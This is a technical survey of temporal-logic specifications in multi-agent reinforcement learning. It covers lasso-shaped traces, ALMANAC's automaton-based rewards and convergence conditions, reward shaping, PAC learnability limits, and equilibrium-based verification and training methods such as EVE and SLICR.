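Every satisfiable LTL formula has a satisfying trace that consists of a finite prefix followed by a repeating cycle. The formula's Büchi automaton has finitely many states, so an accepting run must return to some accepting state. The labels up to the first visit to that state form the prefix, and the labels from there to the next visit form the cycle. Repeating the cycle takes the automaton through the accepting state infinitely often, so the trace satisfies the formula. If the map has finitely many places and the robots' moves are predictable, a planner can apply the same argument to the map and the automaton together to ensure that the robots can drive the route.

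The planner can then check an endless plan by inspecting a finite list:

| Formula | Condition on the plan |
|---|---|
| F a | a is true somewhere in the prefix or the cycle |
| G a | a is true throughout the prefix and the cycle |
| GF a | a is true somewhere in the cycle |
| FG a | a is true throughout the cycle |
| G(a → F b) | b is true somewhere in the cycle; or a is never true in the cycle, and b follows or accompanies every a in the prefix |

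*From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (Mascle, Neider and colleagues, 2018) uses short plans of this kind to distinguish the operators. The trace ∅, ({b0})^ω satisfies FG b0 but not G b0. The trace (∅, {b0})^ω satisfies GF b0 but not FG b0, and {b0}, (∅)^ω satisfies F b0 but none of the other three formulas.

If each robot has its own cycle, the plan also has to set the cycles' relative timing. Suppose robot 0 is in blue at steps 0, 4, 8, …, and robot 1 is in green at steps 1, 7, 13, …. Both robots return forever, but b0 ∧ g1 is never true because robot 0's visits fall on even steps and robot 1's on odd ones. If robot 1 starts one step later, the visits coincide at steps 8, 20, 32, …. The joint cycle is 12 steps long, although the individual cycles are only 4 and 6 steps long. Physical robots rarely keep such exact time, so a team plan can instead specify the order of events and make whichever robot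 arrives first wait.

### Why a finite run cannot confirm recurrence

No finite run, however long, can confirm or refute GF b0 or FG b0, because it always has some continuations that satisfy the formula and others that violate it. Even if robot 0 has visited blue 1,000 times in a test, the infinite trace violates GF b0 if the robot never goes back. If the robot has never been in blue, it can still start going there regularly, and the trace then satisfies GF b0. Mascle and colleagues point out that a prefix also can't distinguish between the two formulas.

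A response rule alone is just as elusive. Under G(b0 → F y1), if no request is pending, robot 0 may enter blue at the next step and robot 1 may never answer. If a request is pending, robot 1 may answer it at the next step, and robot 0 may never make another. Bauer and colleagues' 2008 paper therefore calls the inconclusive verdict on such rules "quite ugly", as they are common in practice. In the 2011 paper, they tried 97 LTL formulas from the catalogue and found that, for 43 of them, no finite trace could ever settle the matter. (Elsewhere the paper gives the number as 44.)

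A clause such as G ¬y0 makes failure detectable in a finite run, but not success. One step in yellow violates GF b0 ∧ G ¬y0, but a finite run that avoids yellow doesn't determine whether the formula holds. Guo and colleagues therefore report violations and visits to accepting states for their infinite-horizon tasks, rather than a success rate.

A repeated label doesn't prove that a system has entered a cycle. A deterministic system that returns to exactly the same state, including the robots' memories, will repeat what it did since it was last there. But Bauer and colleagues caution that observations of a running system usually show only part of its state. If the policy or the environment is random, even an exact return doesn't guarantee that the same thing will happen again.

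A designer who needs a pass-or-fail test can require a fixed number of rounds instead. The formula F(b0 ∧ F(m0 ∧ F(b0 ∧ F m0))) requires robot 0 to go from blue to magenta twice, if the zones don't overlap. It is co-safe, so a finite run is enough to show that it holds, but a robot that passes may stop after the second round.

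## Turning formulas into rewards for a team

A learning agent needs a reward at every step, but a formula is only true or false of a whole trace. In 2021, Hammond and colleagues published ALMANAC (Automaton/Logic Multi-Agent Natural Actor-Critic), the first method proven to converge when learning from several formulas in full LTL with several agents. The team learns in a product game that combines the environment with the formulas' automata, and it receives rewards for visits to the automata's accepting states.

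### Building the product game

The construction starts from a Markov game and one automaton for each formula. For example, in a coarse model of the floor, each robot is either in one of the four coloured areas or on open floor, so two robots have 5 × 5 = 25 joint positions. The automaton for F(b0 ∧ F g0) has three states, and the one for G(b0 → F y1) has two. A state of the product game consists of both robots' positions and the current state of each automaton, so the game has 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 states.

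Each step of the product game runs as follows:

1. Every robot chooses an action, and its choice may depend on the whole product state.
2. The environment moves to a new state s′ with the same probability as in the original game.
3. Each automaton reads the label L(s′) and moves to its next state.

If an automaton is limit-deterministic, only the robots assigned to its formula can choose its jump.

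If the robots start on open floor and the zones are separate, only 93 of the 150 states can occur. For example, robot 0 cannot be in blue while the first automaton is still waiting for blue, and no request can be pending before robot 0 has been in blue. Training doesn't require a full list of states, because it is enough to track each automaton's current state. The learner still has to find good actions for all the states that matter, and their number grows quickly. Ten robots on this floor, each with its own three-state automaton, have 15^10 product states, or about 577 billion. Terashima, Kobayashi and Yamashita (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Temporal Logic Specifications*, extended a single-agent method directly to teams and ran into technical problems as the number of agents grew. They proposed a second method with an aggregator and compared the two on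 a surveillance task.

Under this definition, the automata begin in their initial states and first read the label of the state that follows the first action. They skip the starting state's label, which can cause errors. For example, if robot 0 starts in blue, the automaton for "blue, then green" misses that visit. A programmer can avoid this by having the automata read the starting label before the first action.

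### Several formulas, one objective

ALMANAC looks for a joint policy π that maximises a weighted sum of satisfaction probabilities:

Σⱼ wⱼ Pr^π(s ⊨ φⱼ)

Here wⱼ is the weight of formula φⱼ. This goal differs from satisfying all the formulas together. Suppose the formulas are F b0 and F g1, and the robots share one battery. If they split the charge, both arrive with probability 0.4 and otherwise neither does. If they toss a fair coin for the whole charge, exactly one arrives. With weights that add up to 1, the coin toss scores 0.5 and splitting scores 0.4, whatever the individual weights are. But the probability of satisfying F b0 ∧ F g1 is 0.4 with splitting and 0 with the coin toss. Hammond and colleagues make the same point with their own small game and leave the choice of objective to the designer.

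Separate automata also store less information than one automaton for the conjunction. Suppose robot 0 moves along a corridor with blue at one end, green at the other and open floor between them, and the formulas are GF b0 and GF g0. Whenever the robot is on open floor, both automata are in their non-accepting states, whichever end it has just come from. A deterministic policy that depends only on the product state must therefore always turn the same way, so it satisfies only one formula. A policy that turns at random satisfies both with probability 1. Hammond and colleagues state that some optimal joint policy is always deterministic, which is not true in this case. ALMANAC uses random policies, so it can still represent the solution. An automaton for GF b0 ∧ GF g0 would record which zone is due next, so a deterministic policy would be enough.

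### Rewards in accepting states

For each formula, ALMANAC gives a reward of 1 when the automaton is in an accepting state and 0 otherwise. It discounts later rewards by γ at each accepting state and does not discount them elsewhere.

Ordinary discounting reduces a reward for every step taken before it arrives, so it can favour speed over reliability. Suppose one route to blue takes 50 steps and succeeds with probability 0.9, while another takes 10 steps and succeeds with probability 0.7. With a single reward on arrival and a discount of 0.98 per step, the long route is worth about 0.33 and the short one about 0.57, so the agent learns the less reliable route. Under ALMANAC's rule, the steps before the first accepting state do not reduce the reward, so the long route is worth more.

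A run that visits accepting states infinitely often earns 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), however long the gaps between visits. A run that makes only f visits violates the formula but still earns (1 − γ^f)/(1 − γ). This partial reward can lead the team to prefer a policy that is less likely to satisfy the formula. Suppose policy A satisfies the formula with probability 0.6 and otherwise earns nothing, while policy B satisfies it with probability 0.5 and otherwise makes three accepting visits before it fails. At γ = 0.9, a satisfying run earns 10 and a run with three visits earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. A's value is therefore 0.6 × 10 = 6, and B's is higher, at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2.71 = 6.355.

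| γ | Value of A | Value of B | Policy the team prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 6.36 | B, the worse one |
| 0.99 | 60 | 51.5 | A, the better one |

In general, if the better policy satisfies the formula with probability a and otherwise earns nothing, and the worse one satisfies it with probability b and otherwise makes f visits, the ranking is correct when γ^f > (1 − a)/(1 − b). In this example, γ³ must exceed 0.8, so γ must be above about 0.928. If B's failed runs made 10 visits instead of three, γ would have to exceed 0.978, and with 100 visits, 0.998.

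Hammond and colleagues prove that some γ below 1 always ranks the best policies first. Their proof relies on a maximum number of accepting visits across all failed runs, but that maximum may not exist. For example, a robot that patrols well but has a 1% chance of breaking down each round can complete any number of rounds before it fails. The result still holds for a single formula in a finite game, because (1 − γ) times a policy's value approaches its satisfaction probability as γ approaches 1, and there are only finitely many deterministic policies to compare. The designer can't determine which γ to use from either argument, since the answer depends on probabilities that the agents haven't learned yet.

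### Patient updates

Q-learning, a standard learning rule, can go wrong without a discount between rewards. It estimates the value of each action from its reward and the estimated value of the next state. Hammond and colleagues analyse a game in which, in effect, robot 0 stands beside the blue zone and can either wait or try to enter. Trying succeeds with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves the robot stuck forever. At γ = 0.9, success is worth 10, so trying is worth 1. Waiting is also worth 1, because the robot can still try later without a discount.

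Suppose the first few attempts happen to succeed. In their calculation, the estimate for trying rises to 1.45 after two updates. If the robot then waits several times, each update moves the estimate for waiting towards 1.45, and after five updates it is 1.036. More experience corrects the estimate for trying, which falls back to 1. But the estimate for waiting can never fall, because waiting leads back to the same state, so the update compares the estimate with itself. The robot then waits forever, so its satisfaction probability is 0 instead of 0.1.

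ALMANAC avoids this with what Hammond and colleagues call patient updates. It keeps a list of the states visited since the last reward and updates their values only when the next reward arrives or the run reaches a state whose estimated value is 0. If a reward arrives, the new target for every state on the list is 1 + γV, where V is the estimated value of the rewarding state. If the run reaches a state valued at 0, the target is 0. Repeating a loop without rewards can therefore no longer raise the estimated values of its states.

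Even when the values are correct, waiting and trying are tied, so a robot could put off the attempt indefinitely. ALMANAC therefore learns a second, "hasty" value for each formula, with ordinary discounting at every step. Among the policies that are best by the patient values, it chooses one that is best by the hasty values, so it favors speed only when that doesn't lower the probability of satisfaction.

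### The convergence theorem and its conditions

ALMANAC is an actor-critic method. The critics estimate values, and the agents use those estimates to improve their policies, which are the actors. The critics learn fastest and the policies slowest, so each policy update can treat the estimates as settled.

The policy the algorithm converges to depends on how the robots store their policies. If each robot stores only its own, the team reaches a joint policy that no robot can improve by changing alone, but which may be far from the best. Suppose two robots get one attempt to meet. They succeed with probability 0.9 if both go to blue and 0.6 if both go to green, and always fail if they split up. If both have learned to go to green, neither gains by switching alone. To reach the global optimum, every robot has to store the whole joint policy, and all of them must use the same random numbers so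 that they pick the same joint action. This takes more memory and computation.

Most of the theorem's eight conditions concern the smoothness of the policies and the quality of the approximations, but one is hard to reconcile with the automata. It requires that under any policy the team can get from every product state to every other. An automaton for (¬m1) U g0 cannot leave "done" or "failed", and a limit-deterministic automaton cannot leave its accepting half. ALMANAC restarts episodes at random, which returns the team to earlier states during training, but the condition as stated applies to the game without restarts.

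The theorem also allows for an error, which for each formula is proportional to

√e · M / ((1 − γ)P)

where e measures how badly the chosen type of policy fits the problem, M is the longest average wait between rewards on successful runs, and P is the probability that the optimal policy satisfies the formula. The error disappears if e = 0, as it does when the policy is a table with a separate entry for each state. Otherwise γ creates a dilemma. It must be close to 1 to rank the policies correctly, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the factor 1/(1 − γ) ten times as large.

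### ALMANAC on random games

Hammond and colleagues tested the algorithm on random games with one to five agents, 2 to 1,024 states and one or two formulas. For each combination, they generated ten games and trained for 5,000 episodes. They then used the probabilistic model checker PRISM to compute how far the learned policies fell short of the optimum.

PRISM had 16 GB of memory and twelve hours for each of the 100 combinations, which was enough to produce results for 75 of them, but for none of the games with 1,024 states. Across those 75, the errors range from 0.01 to 0.54, with a mean of about 0.21. If the best possible score were 0.9, a typical learned policy would score about 0.7. The errors do not grow steadily with the size of the game. The largest, 0.54, came from two agents in games with two states, while a single agent in games with 512 states had errors of 0.19 and 0.25.

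Performance after 5,000 episodes thus falls well short of the theorem's result, which holds in the limit of unlimited training. The experiments don't show how much of the gap comes from short training, an unsuitable γ or local optima. Hammond and colleagues call the results preliminary. They didn't compare ALMANAC with other learning methods, arguing that none was designed for such tasks.

### Extended Markov Games

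León and Belardinelli built a similar product for co-safe formulas a year before ALMANAC and called it an Extended Markov Game. Each formula has a deterministic finite automaton, every agent can see the current state of all the automata, and the team earns a reward when an automaton reaches a final state. Because a co-safe formula is satisfied in finitely many steps, the method needs no jumps or special discounting.

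In the experiments, León and Belardinelli used a denser reward: −1 for each step on which the automaton stays where it is, 0 when it moves to a new intermediate state, and +1 when the task is complete. The penalty encourages speed. If a formula contained prohibitions and a violation ended the episode, the penalty could also encourage failure, because a robot 50 steps from its goal could avoid almost 50 penalties by failing at once. The test tasks were sequences and combinations of "eventually", so the agents could run out of time but not violate the formula.

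The experiments used a Minecraft-style grid world with two agents and two sets of ten tasks. To make shears, for example, the agents had to collect wood and iron and use a workbench. Each agent learned independently with its own neural networks. Teams earned more reward than a single agent on the same kind of map, typically because one agent fetched the material while the other waited at the tool. The agents had learned to divide the work, but two agents would probably finish such tasks sooner than one anyway.

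One of the two algorithms, I-LPOPL, trained a separate network for each possible remaining part of a task, such as "use the workbench" once the agents have the wood. It needed fewer training steps than the other, I-DQN-L, but took 11 to 14 hours of computing instead of about 2. Its performance also dropped at times. León and Belardinelli explain that when networks were trained on experience from other tasks, that experience no longer included agents obstructing each other, so the networks lost the cooperative behavior they had learned.

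### Rewarding progress and coordination

Rewards at the end of a long task are rare, and researchers often add smaller ones to guide the agents, which they call reward shaping. Liu, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding Multi-agent Multi-task Reinforcement Learning by a Hierarchical Framework*, use +1 when a co-safe formula is satisfied and −1 otherwise. Instead of an automaton, their agents carry the part of the formula that remains to be done. To this reward they add

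V_min − γV_max

where V_min and V_max are the lowest and highest evaluations that the agents' latest actions received. With evaluations of 2 and 5 and γ = 0.9, the term is 2 − 4.5 = −2.5, so the team loses reward when one agent lags behind.

In their algorithm, MHLRS, each agent also has a high-level controller that picks the next subgoal and a low-level controller that carries it out. The table shows the average reward on random maps, summed over ten tasks worth +1 or −1 each. In the last column, the agents also had to be in a shelter at night.

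| Method | Fixed order | Flexible order | Shelter at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHLRS | 3.81 | 4.71 | 0.51 |
| MHLRS without the shaping term | 3.20 | 3.39 | 0.29 |
| MHLRS without LTL | 0.91 | 0.91 | −0.58 |
| I-LPOPL | −7.57 | −6.52 | −5.78 |

A score of 3.81 corresponds to about 6.9 of the ten tasks. Removing the shaping term hurts performance much less than removing LTL. But even without LTL, MHLRS beats I-LPOPL, which has LTL, by a wide margin, so most of the improvement over that earlier method probably comes from the two-level controllers rather than the logic.

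*Logic-based Task Representation and Reward Shaping in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Doshi, 2025) bases the extra reward on progress through the automaton. Automaton states that can reach each other get the same progress level, and each one-way move leads to the next level. In "blue, then green", the three states have levels 0, 1 and 2. For GF b0, both states have level 0 because the robot can always go back and forth between them, so the method gives no guidance for a patrol.

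Shaping can also change which policy is best. Doshi cites a result by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell that rules this out if the extra reward has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function of the state and s′ is the state after s. But the reward in the experiments is 50 times the progress level. At γ = 0.9, a robot that stays at level 1 forever receives 50 per step, for a discounted total of 500. If the episode ends on completion, the robot receives 100 once for finishing, so it does better by never finishing. With Φ equal to 50 times the level, the robot would receive 45 on reaching level 1 and lose 5 on every further step there, for a discounted total of zero. The shaping term of Liu and colleagues doesn't have this form either, because it compares different agents at one moment instead of one state with the next.

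Doshi tested the method with a central controller for two robots in a deterministic grid world, and reports that shaping greatly shortens training. The published run times are for robots with ready-made skills, such as going to a goal, and robots that can only move one cell at a time, so they don't measure the effect of shaping. On a 12 × 12 grid, training took 294 seconds with the skills and 495 without, but on the three smaller grids it was slower with the skills.

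### Limits on what any algorithm can learn

ALMANAC's theorem does not bound the number of episodes needed to learn a good policy, and for most formulas no algorithm can guarantee such a bound. The usual standard for such a bound is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A PAC algorithm must, with high probability, produce a policy within a chosen distance of the optimum. The number of samples it needs may depend on that distance, the required probability, and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

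Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that PAC algorithms exist only for formulas whose truth is always settled within a fixed number of steps, such as b0 ∨ X b0. This excludes many co-safe formulas. F b0, for example, is excluded because a visit to blue satisfies it but may come arbitrarily late. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, also proved that some LTL formulas have no PAC algorithm. Both results concern single agents, but they carry over to teams because a single agent is a team of one.

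An example shows why F b0 is so hard. Robot 0 has two buttons. In world 1, the left button moves it into blue with probability p, and the right button drops it into a pit with probability p. Otherwise, pressing a button does nothing. In world 2, the buttons are swapped. However small p is, the robot reaches blue with probability 1 if it keeps pressing the correct button and never reaches it if it keeps pressing the wrong one.

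Suppose an algorithm is claimed to need only a million samples, and let p be one in a billion. The chance that anything happens during training is at most 0.1%, so the data almost always look the same in both worlds. Any policy the algorithm returns will do badly in at least one of them. Pressing the buttons at random succeeds with probability 0.5 in both, far below the optimum of 1. More samples don't help, because p can be smaller still.

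The problem disappears with a deadline of 1,000 steps, because even the correct button succeeds with a probability of only about one in a million, so choosing the wrong one makes almost no difference. Ordinary discounting has the same effect because it makes distant rewards nearly worthless. ALMANAC's discounting avoids this because waiting does not reduce the reward.

Alur and colleagues describe the underlying problem as a lack of robustness. If robot 0 never slips into yellow, G ¬y0 holds with probability 1. If it has a one-in-a-billion chance of slipping at each step, the formula holds with probability 0. A small change in the probabilities changes a discounted sum of rewards only slightly, and Alur and colleagues prove that no translation from LTL to such rewards can robustly preserve near-optimal policies.

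### Extra assumptions and average rewards

Giving the learner more information is one way around the limit. Alur and colleagues point to an earlier PAC algorithm for LTL that requires knowledge of which transitions have nonzero probability. In the example, this knowledge identifies the correct button before training starts. Designers of simulated floors may have it, but in a physical environment they would need to know every way things can go wrong.

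*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) presents another algorithm with a PAC guarantee, for LTL and the larger class of omega-regular objectives. The impossibility proof implies that the number of samples any such algorithm needs must depend on more than the size of the problem, such as how long a good policy takes to succeed, which is about a billion steps in the two-button example.

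Another approach is to change the objective. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) identifies a class of objectives for which the guarantee is possible. Roughly, an objective is continuous if two runs that agree for long enough must have nearly the same value. Discounted sums have this property, but F b0 doesn't. A run that first reaches blue after a million steps can be identical until then to a run that never reaches blue, yet the first has value 1 and the second has value 0.

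*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) keeps the formula but replaces discounted rewards with the average reward per step over an endless run. Three accepting visits before a failure then add nothing to the average, so policy B loses its unfair advantage. But giving a reward of 1 for every accepting visit can still rank a less successful policy higher. A policy that succeeds with probability 0.6 and visits an accepting state every second step would average 0.3, while one that succeeds with probability 0.5 and is always in an accepting state would average 0.5. The translation therefore uses a reward machine, which gives the rewards the extra memory needed to correct for differences in how often successful runs visit accepting states.

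The paper requires that any policy with the highest average reward also has the highest satisfaction probability, whatever the transition probabilities are. The designer therefore doesn't have to guess γ. The result also settles a question that Alur and colleagues had left open, whether an algorithm can learn optimal policies for LTL in the limit without information it cannot have. The PAC limit still applies, because the two buttons are just as hard to tell apart when the robot earns 1 per step in blue.

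A team with a central controller can be treated as a single agent whose action is the team's joint action, so the translation applies directly. A designer who needs a guarantee after a known amount of training can add a fixed deadline to the formula. This requires a clock in the product state, and with a limit of 1,000 steps, the clock multiplies the number of states by up to about 1,000.

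## Agents with different or conflicting formulas

The agents in the preceding sections shared one objective, either a single formula or a weighted sum. Robots with different owners may instead each have their own formula. A list of these formulas, (φ0, φ1), differs from the conjunction φ0 ∧ φ1 because a run that violates φ1 is a failure for the whole team under the conjunction but can still be a complete success for robot 0 under the list.

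### One zone, two goals

Suppose the blue zone has room for one robot. Two robots start outside it, and at each step each robot either claims blue or stays out. If only one robot claims blue, it is there at the next step, but if both claim it, they block each other and neither is in blue. Robot 0's formula is GF b0 and robot 1's is GF b1.

A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its own satisfaction probability by changing only its own policy. This game has several:

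- The robots claim blue on alternate steps. Both formulas hold with probability 1, so neither robot can do better.
- Robot 0 always claims blue and robot 1 always stays out. Robot 1's formula fails, but claiming blue would only block both robots.
- Both always claim blue. Neither ever gets in, and neither gains by giving way.

If robot 1's formula is instead G ¬b0, "robot 0 is never in blue", the two robots' formulas can't both hold. Robot 1 can guarantee its own with probability 1 by always claiming blue, so in every equilibrium it satisfies its formula with probability 1 and robot 0 always fails.

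| Criterion | Robot 1's formula is GF b1 | Robot 1's formula is G ¬b0 |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | Take turns | No recommendation, since every joint policy scores 0 |
| Weighted sum | Take turns | Satisfy the formula with the larger weight |
| Nash equilibrium | Take turns, let one robot keep blue, or block each other forever | Keep robot 0 out |

With a weighted sum like ALMANAC's and a weight of 0.6 on GF b0, the best plan is for robot 1 to stand aside. A designer who controls both robots can impose that plan, but if robot 1 has its own owner, that owner can do better by abandoning the plan. In an equilibrium, no owner can gain by deviating alone, but the outcome can still be bad, as with the two robots that block each other forever.

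### Rational verification

Ordinary verification checks whether a formula holds on every run of a system. Rational verification considers only the runs that can occur when the agents play an equilibrium, and checks whether the formula holds in some equilibrium or in all of them. When both robots need blue, GF b0 ∧ GF b1 holds in some equilibria but not all. When robot 1's formula is G ¬b0, that formula holds in every equilibrium but not on every possible run.

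*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) presents a tool for such questions, the Equilibrium Verification Environment (EVE). The user supplies a model of the system, an LTL goal for each agent and an LTL claim. EVE checks whether the claim holds in some or every Nash equilibrium. It can also check whether an equilibrium exists and construct the agents' strategies.

The alternative is to require a system to work whatever the other agents do, which can be far too cautious. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car, which is best left locked in a garage if all other drivers might conspire to kill the passenger.

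A designer may control only one agent and want its goal to hold for every rational response of the others. *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) also studies this problem. Suppose robot 0 claims blue on even steps, and robot 1 needs GF b1. Robot 1 can respond by claiming blue on every step, so that it enters blue on odd steps and blocks robot 0 on even steps. This response is rational because robot 1's own formula holds.

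Robot 0 can prevent this by threatening to claim blue on every later step if robot 1 ever claims it on an even step. Robot 1 would then never enter blue again, so every rational response now leaves the even steps to robot 0, and GF b0 holds.

An agent may have no reason to carry out a threat. A subgame-perfect equilibrium must remain an equilibrium after every possible history, including those that the agents' policies would never produce. Robot 0's threat can meet this condition because, once robot 0 claims blue on every step, robot 1 loses nothing by staying out, and robot 0 then satisfies its formula.

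However, an LTL goal doesn't determine how an agent behaves once the agent can't satisfy it. If robot 1 always keeps robot 0 out of blue, robot 0 has a satisfaction probability of 0 whatever it does. It may drive through a magenta zone full of fragile equipment, and the joint policy is still an equilibrium. Assuming that robot 0 is rational doesn't rule this out, so the designer also needs to add a preference to its goal.

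### Learning equilibria from experience

*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) trains agents without the system model that EVE needs. Each agent has an LTLf formula and a minimum probability of satisfying it, such as "reach the goal without a collision with probability at least 0.75". An automaton tracks each formula, and the agent receives a reward of 1 at the end of the episode if its automaton accepts and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected reward equals the probability of satisfying the formula. The target is an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 0.05, where no agent can gain more than 0.05 by changing only its own policy.

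LTLf formulas are interpreted over finite traces, where GF b0 and GF b1 depend only on whether b0 and b1 hold at the last step. Robots that could satisfy both formulas on an infinite trace by taking turns would instead compete over that step.

In a finite game with a time limit, an equilibrium always exists if the agents can randomise and see the full product state, but it may leave an agent's probability of satisfying its formula below that agent's threshold. When there are several equilibria, the learner has to choose one. Adalat and colleagues' rule is to choose the one with the highest total probability, which can leave one agent below its threshold. If both thresholds are 0.5, for example, the rule selects probabilities of 1 and 0.3 over 0.6 and 0.6.

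This rule is part of Nash-Q, a tabular method that solves a small one-step game at each state. Adalat and colleagues prove that Nash-Q converges to an equilibrium under certain conditions, one of which is that small errors in the estimates don't cause large changes in the chosen equilibrium's values. But Nash-Q finished only the simplest of the eight tasks within the 96-hour limit. The methods that produced the other results have no such guarantee of convergence.

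The table shows each agent's satisfaction probability, with its threshold in brackets. The probabilities are averages over five training runs, each tested on 1,000 new episodes.

| Task | Goals | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuit, one intruder | Guard: nobody reaches the goal. Intruder: reach it without a collision | Guard 0.979 (0.1), intruder 0.020 (0.75) |
| Pursuit, two intruders | The same | Guard 0.011 (0.5), each intruder 0.975 (0.1) |
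| Capture, one intruder | Guard: touch an intruder. Intruder: avoid the guard and all collisions | Guard 0.000 (0.3), intruder 1.000 (0.5) |
| Capture, two intruders | The same | Guard 0.030 (0.05), each intruder 0.969 (0.8) |
| Coins | Collect a coin of one's own colour before one of the other colour | 0.507 and 0.503 (0.4 each) |
| Stag Hunt | Settle on matching choices after hunting stag together twice in a row | 1.000 each (0.9) |
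| Commons Harvest | Collect an apple and never be zapped by another player | 0.817 (0.8), 0.608 (0.7), 0.001 (0.3), 0.005 (0.2) |
| Territory | Be the first to claim a resource alone | 0.923 (0.25), 0.054 (0.2) |

The most successful agent exceeds 0.9 in six of the eight tasks, but Coins and Stag Hunt are the only tasks in which every agent meets its threshold. Opposed goals alone don't explain the failures. In Territory, for example, only one player can be first, but both players would meet their thresholds if each came first in half of the episodes. The way the results were selected favors one-sided outcomes, because for each task Adalat and colleagues chose the learning method whose best agent did best.

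In the capture task with one intruder, the guard cannot meet its threshold of 0.3, however long training lasts. Adalat and colleagues calculated that the intruder can hold the guard to a probability of about 0.130, so the guard can reach at most 0.180 in a 0.05-equilibrium.

The same calculation suggests that the learned policies are not a 0.05-equilibrium. If the guard can succeed with probability 0.130 even against the best intruder, a guard that succeeds in almost no episodes could gain about 0.13 by changing its policy, which is more than the allowed ε of 0.05. Yet the stability test, which trains one agent further while the others stay fixed, showed no possible gain. Adalat and colleagues warn that low scores on this test don't establish stability. With 32 paired test episodes and two agents, the margin of error is about 0.52, about ten times ε.

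### Guarantees against other agents

An LTL formula is true or false of a single trace. The trace ∅, ∅, ∅, … satisfies G ¬b0, but it doesn't show whether robot 1 could have kept robot 0 out or robot 0 simply never tried to enter. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express the difference. In ATL, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ φ means that the agents in coalition A have a strategy that guarantees φ whatever the others do. For the blue zone with room for one:

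- ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ G ¬b0 is true, because robot 1 can always claim blue.
- ⟨⟨0⟩⟩ GF b0 is false, because robot 1 can block robot 0.
- ⟨⟨0, 1⟩⟩ (GF b0 ∧ GF b1) is true, because together the robots can take turns.

ATL itself requires a strategic operator directly in front of each temporal one, so the last two formulas belong to its extension, ATL*.

Strategy Logic goes further by giving strategies names. It has quantifiers over strategies, ∃x ("there is a strategy x") and ∀x ("for every strategy x"), and bindings such as (0, x), "robot 0 follows x". For deterministic strategies, the existence of a Nash equilibrium becomes:

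∃x₀ ∃x₁ ∀y [((0, y)(1, x₁) φ0 → (0, x₀)(1, x₁) φ0) ∧ ((0, x₀)(1, y) φ1 → (0, x₀)(1, x₁) φ1)]

If robot 0 could satisfy φ0 by switching to some y, it must already satisfy φ0 with x₀, and likewise for robot 1.

The order of the quantifiers matters. In *SLICR*, Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a ship that must cross a 3 × 3 grid without meeting a pirate. The ship can go round the left or the right side, and the pirate starts in the centre. No single ship strategy works against every pirate, because a pirate may be waiting on the chosen side. If the quantifiers are reversed, so that each pirate strategy needs only some ship strategy that works against it, the ship can choose its side based on the pirate's strategy. In their worked example with four strategies, a response function that picks the wrong side in one case scores 0.75, and a corrected one scores 1.

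The example also shows a gap between the formula and what the ship can do. A suitable response exists for each pirate, but the ship observes only its own position, so it can't tell which pirate it faces or which response to use.

### Training with Strategy Logic: SLICR

SLICR trains agents for formulas of the form ∀∃ ("for every opponent strategy, a response") or ∃∀ ("one strategy against every opponent"). It first collects a set of opponents, most of them trained with standard methods. After each step, the agent's reward is the robustness of the run so far, a number measuring how well the run satisfies the LTL part of the formula. The robustness of F φ is the highest robustness of φ over the steps, and that of G φ is the lowest.

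For ∀∃ formulas, a network also compresses the agent's own observations into 32 numbers that describe the opponents. It learns this by predicting what the opponents see, what they do now and what they will do over the next five steps. A separate classifier removes training data that comes from opponents acting at random.

"For every opponent" thus becomes an average over a sample of opponents. A policy that beats 90% of them and always loses to the rest scores well but violates the formula.

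The experiments cover a predator-prey game, a football simulator and battles in the video game StarCraft II. The table gives median results against opponents from training and against new ones. Football results are goals, and StarCraft results are percentages of battles won.

| Task | ∀∃, familiar / new | ∃∀, familiar / new |
|---|---|---|
| Football, defenders behind the attacker | 47 / 37 | 12 / 14 |
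| Football, two defenders in front | 40 / 44 | 24 / 12 |
| StarCraft, map 3m | 99 / 89 | 96 / 87 |
| StarCraft, map 2s3z | 98 / 98 | 98 / 92 |
| StarCraft, map 3s_vs_3z | 100 / 86 | 98 / 87 |

Adapting to the opponents helps much more in football than in StarCraft, where one fixed strategy is almost as good. The ∀∃ networks are also larger, with about 630,000 parameters in football compared with 334,000 for ∃∀, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the quantifiers.

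Rafieioskouei and colleagues compare SLICR with LIAM, an earlier method that also infers opponents' behavior from an agent's own observations. On 3s_vs_3z, SLICR won all its battles against familiar opponents, while LIAM won about 40%. Against new opponents, SLICR won about 90% and LIAM hardly any. However, LIAM learned from the environments' usual rewards, so part of the gap comes from the formula. With those rewards, SLICR's win rate on this map was at times 30 to 35 points lower, though it eventually caught up against familiar opponents.

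### Comparing several runs: HyPOLE

LTL also can't express requirements that compare one run with another. Suppose an observer who sees only robot 1 must not be able to tell whether robot 0 has visited blue. For every run, there must then be another run in which robot 1's labels are the same at every step, and robot 0 must visit blue in exactly one of the two. Such a requirement on a set of runs is called a hyperproperty.

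No LTL formula can express this secrecy requirement. Suppose a system has two runs in which robot 1 does the same thing, but robot 0 visits blue in only one of them. The system meets the requirement because the observer can't tell whether robot 0 visits blue. If we delete the run without the visit, the system no longer meets the requirement, because the observer then knows that robot 0 visits blue. But if every run of a system satisfies an LTL formula, the runs that remain after a deletion still satisfy it.

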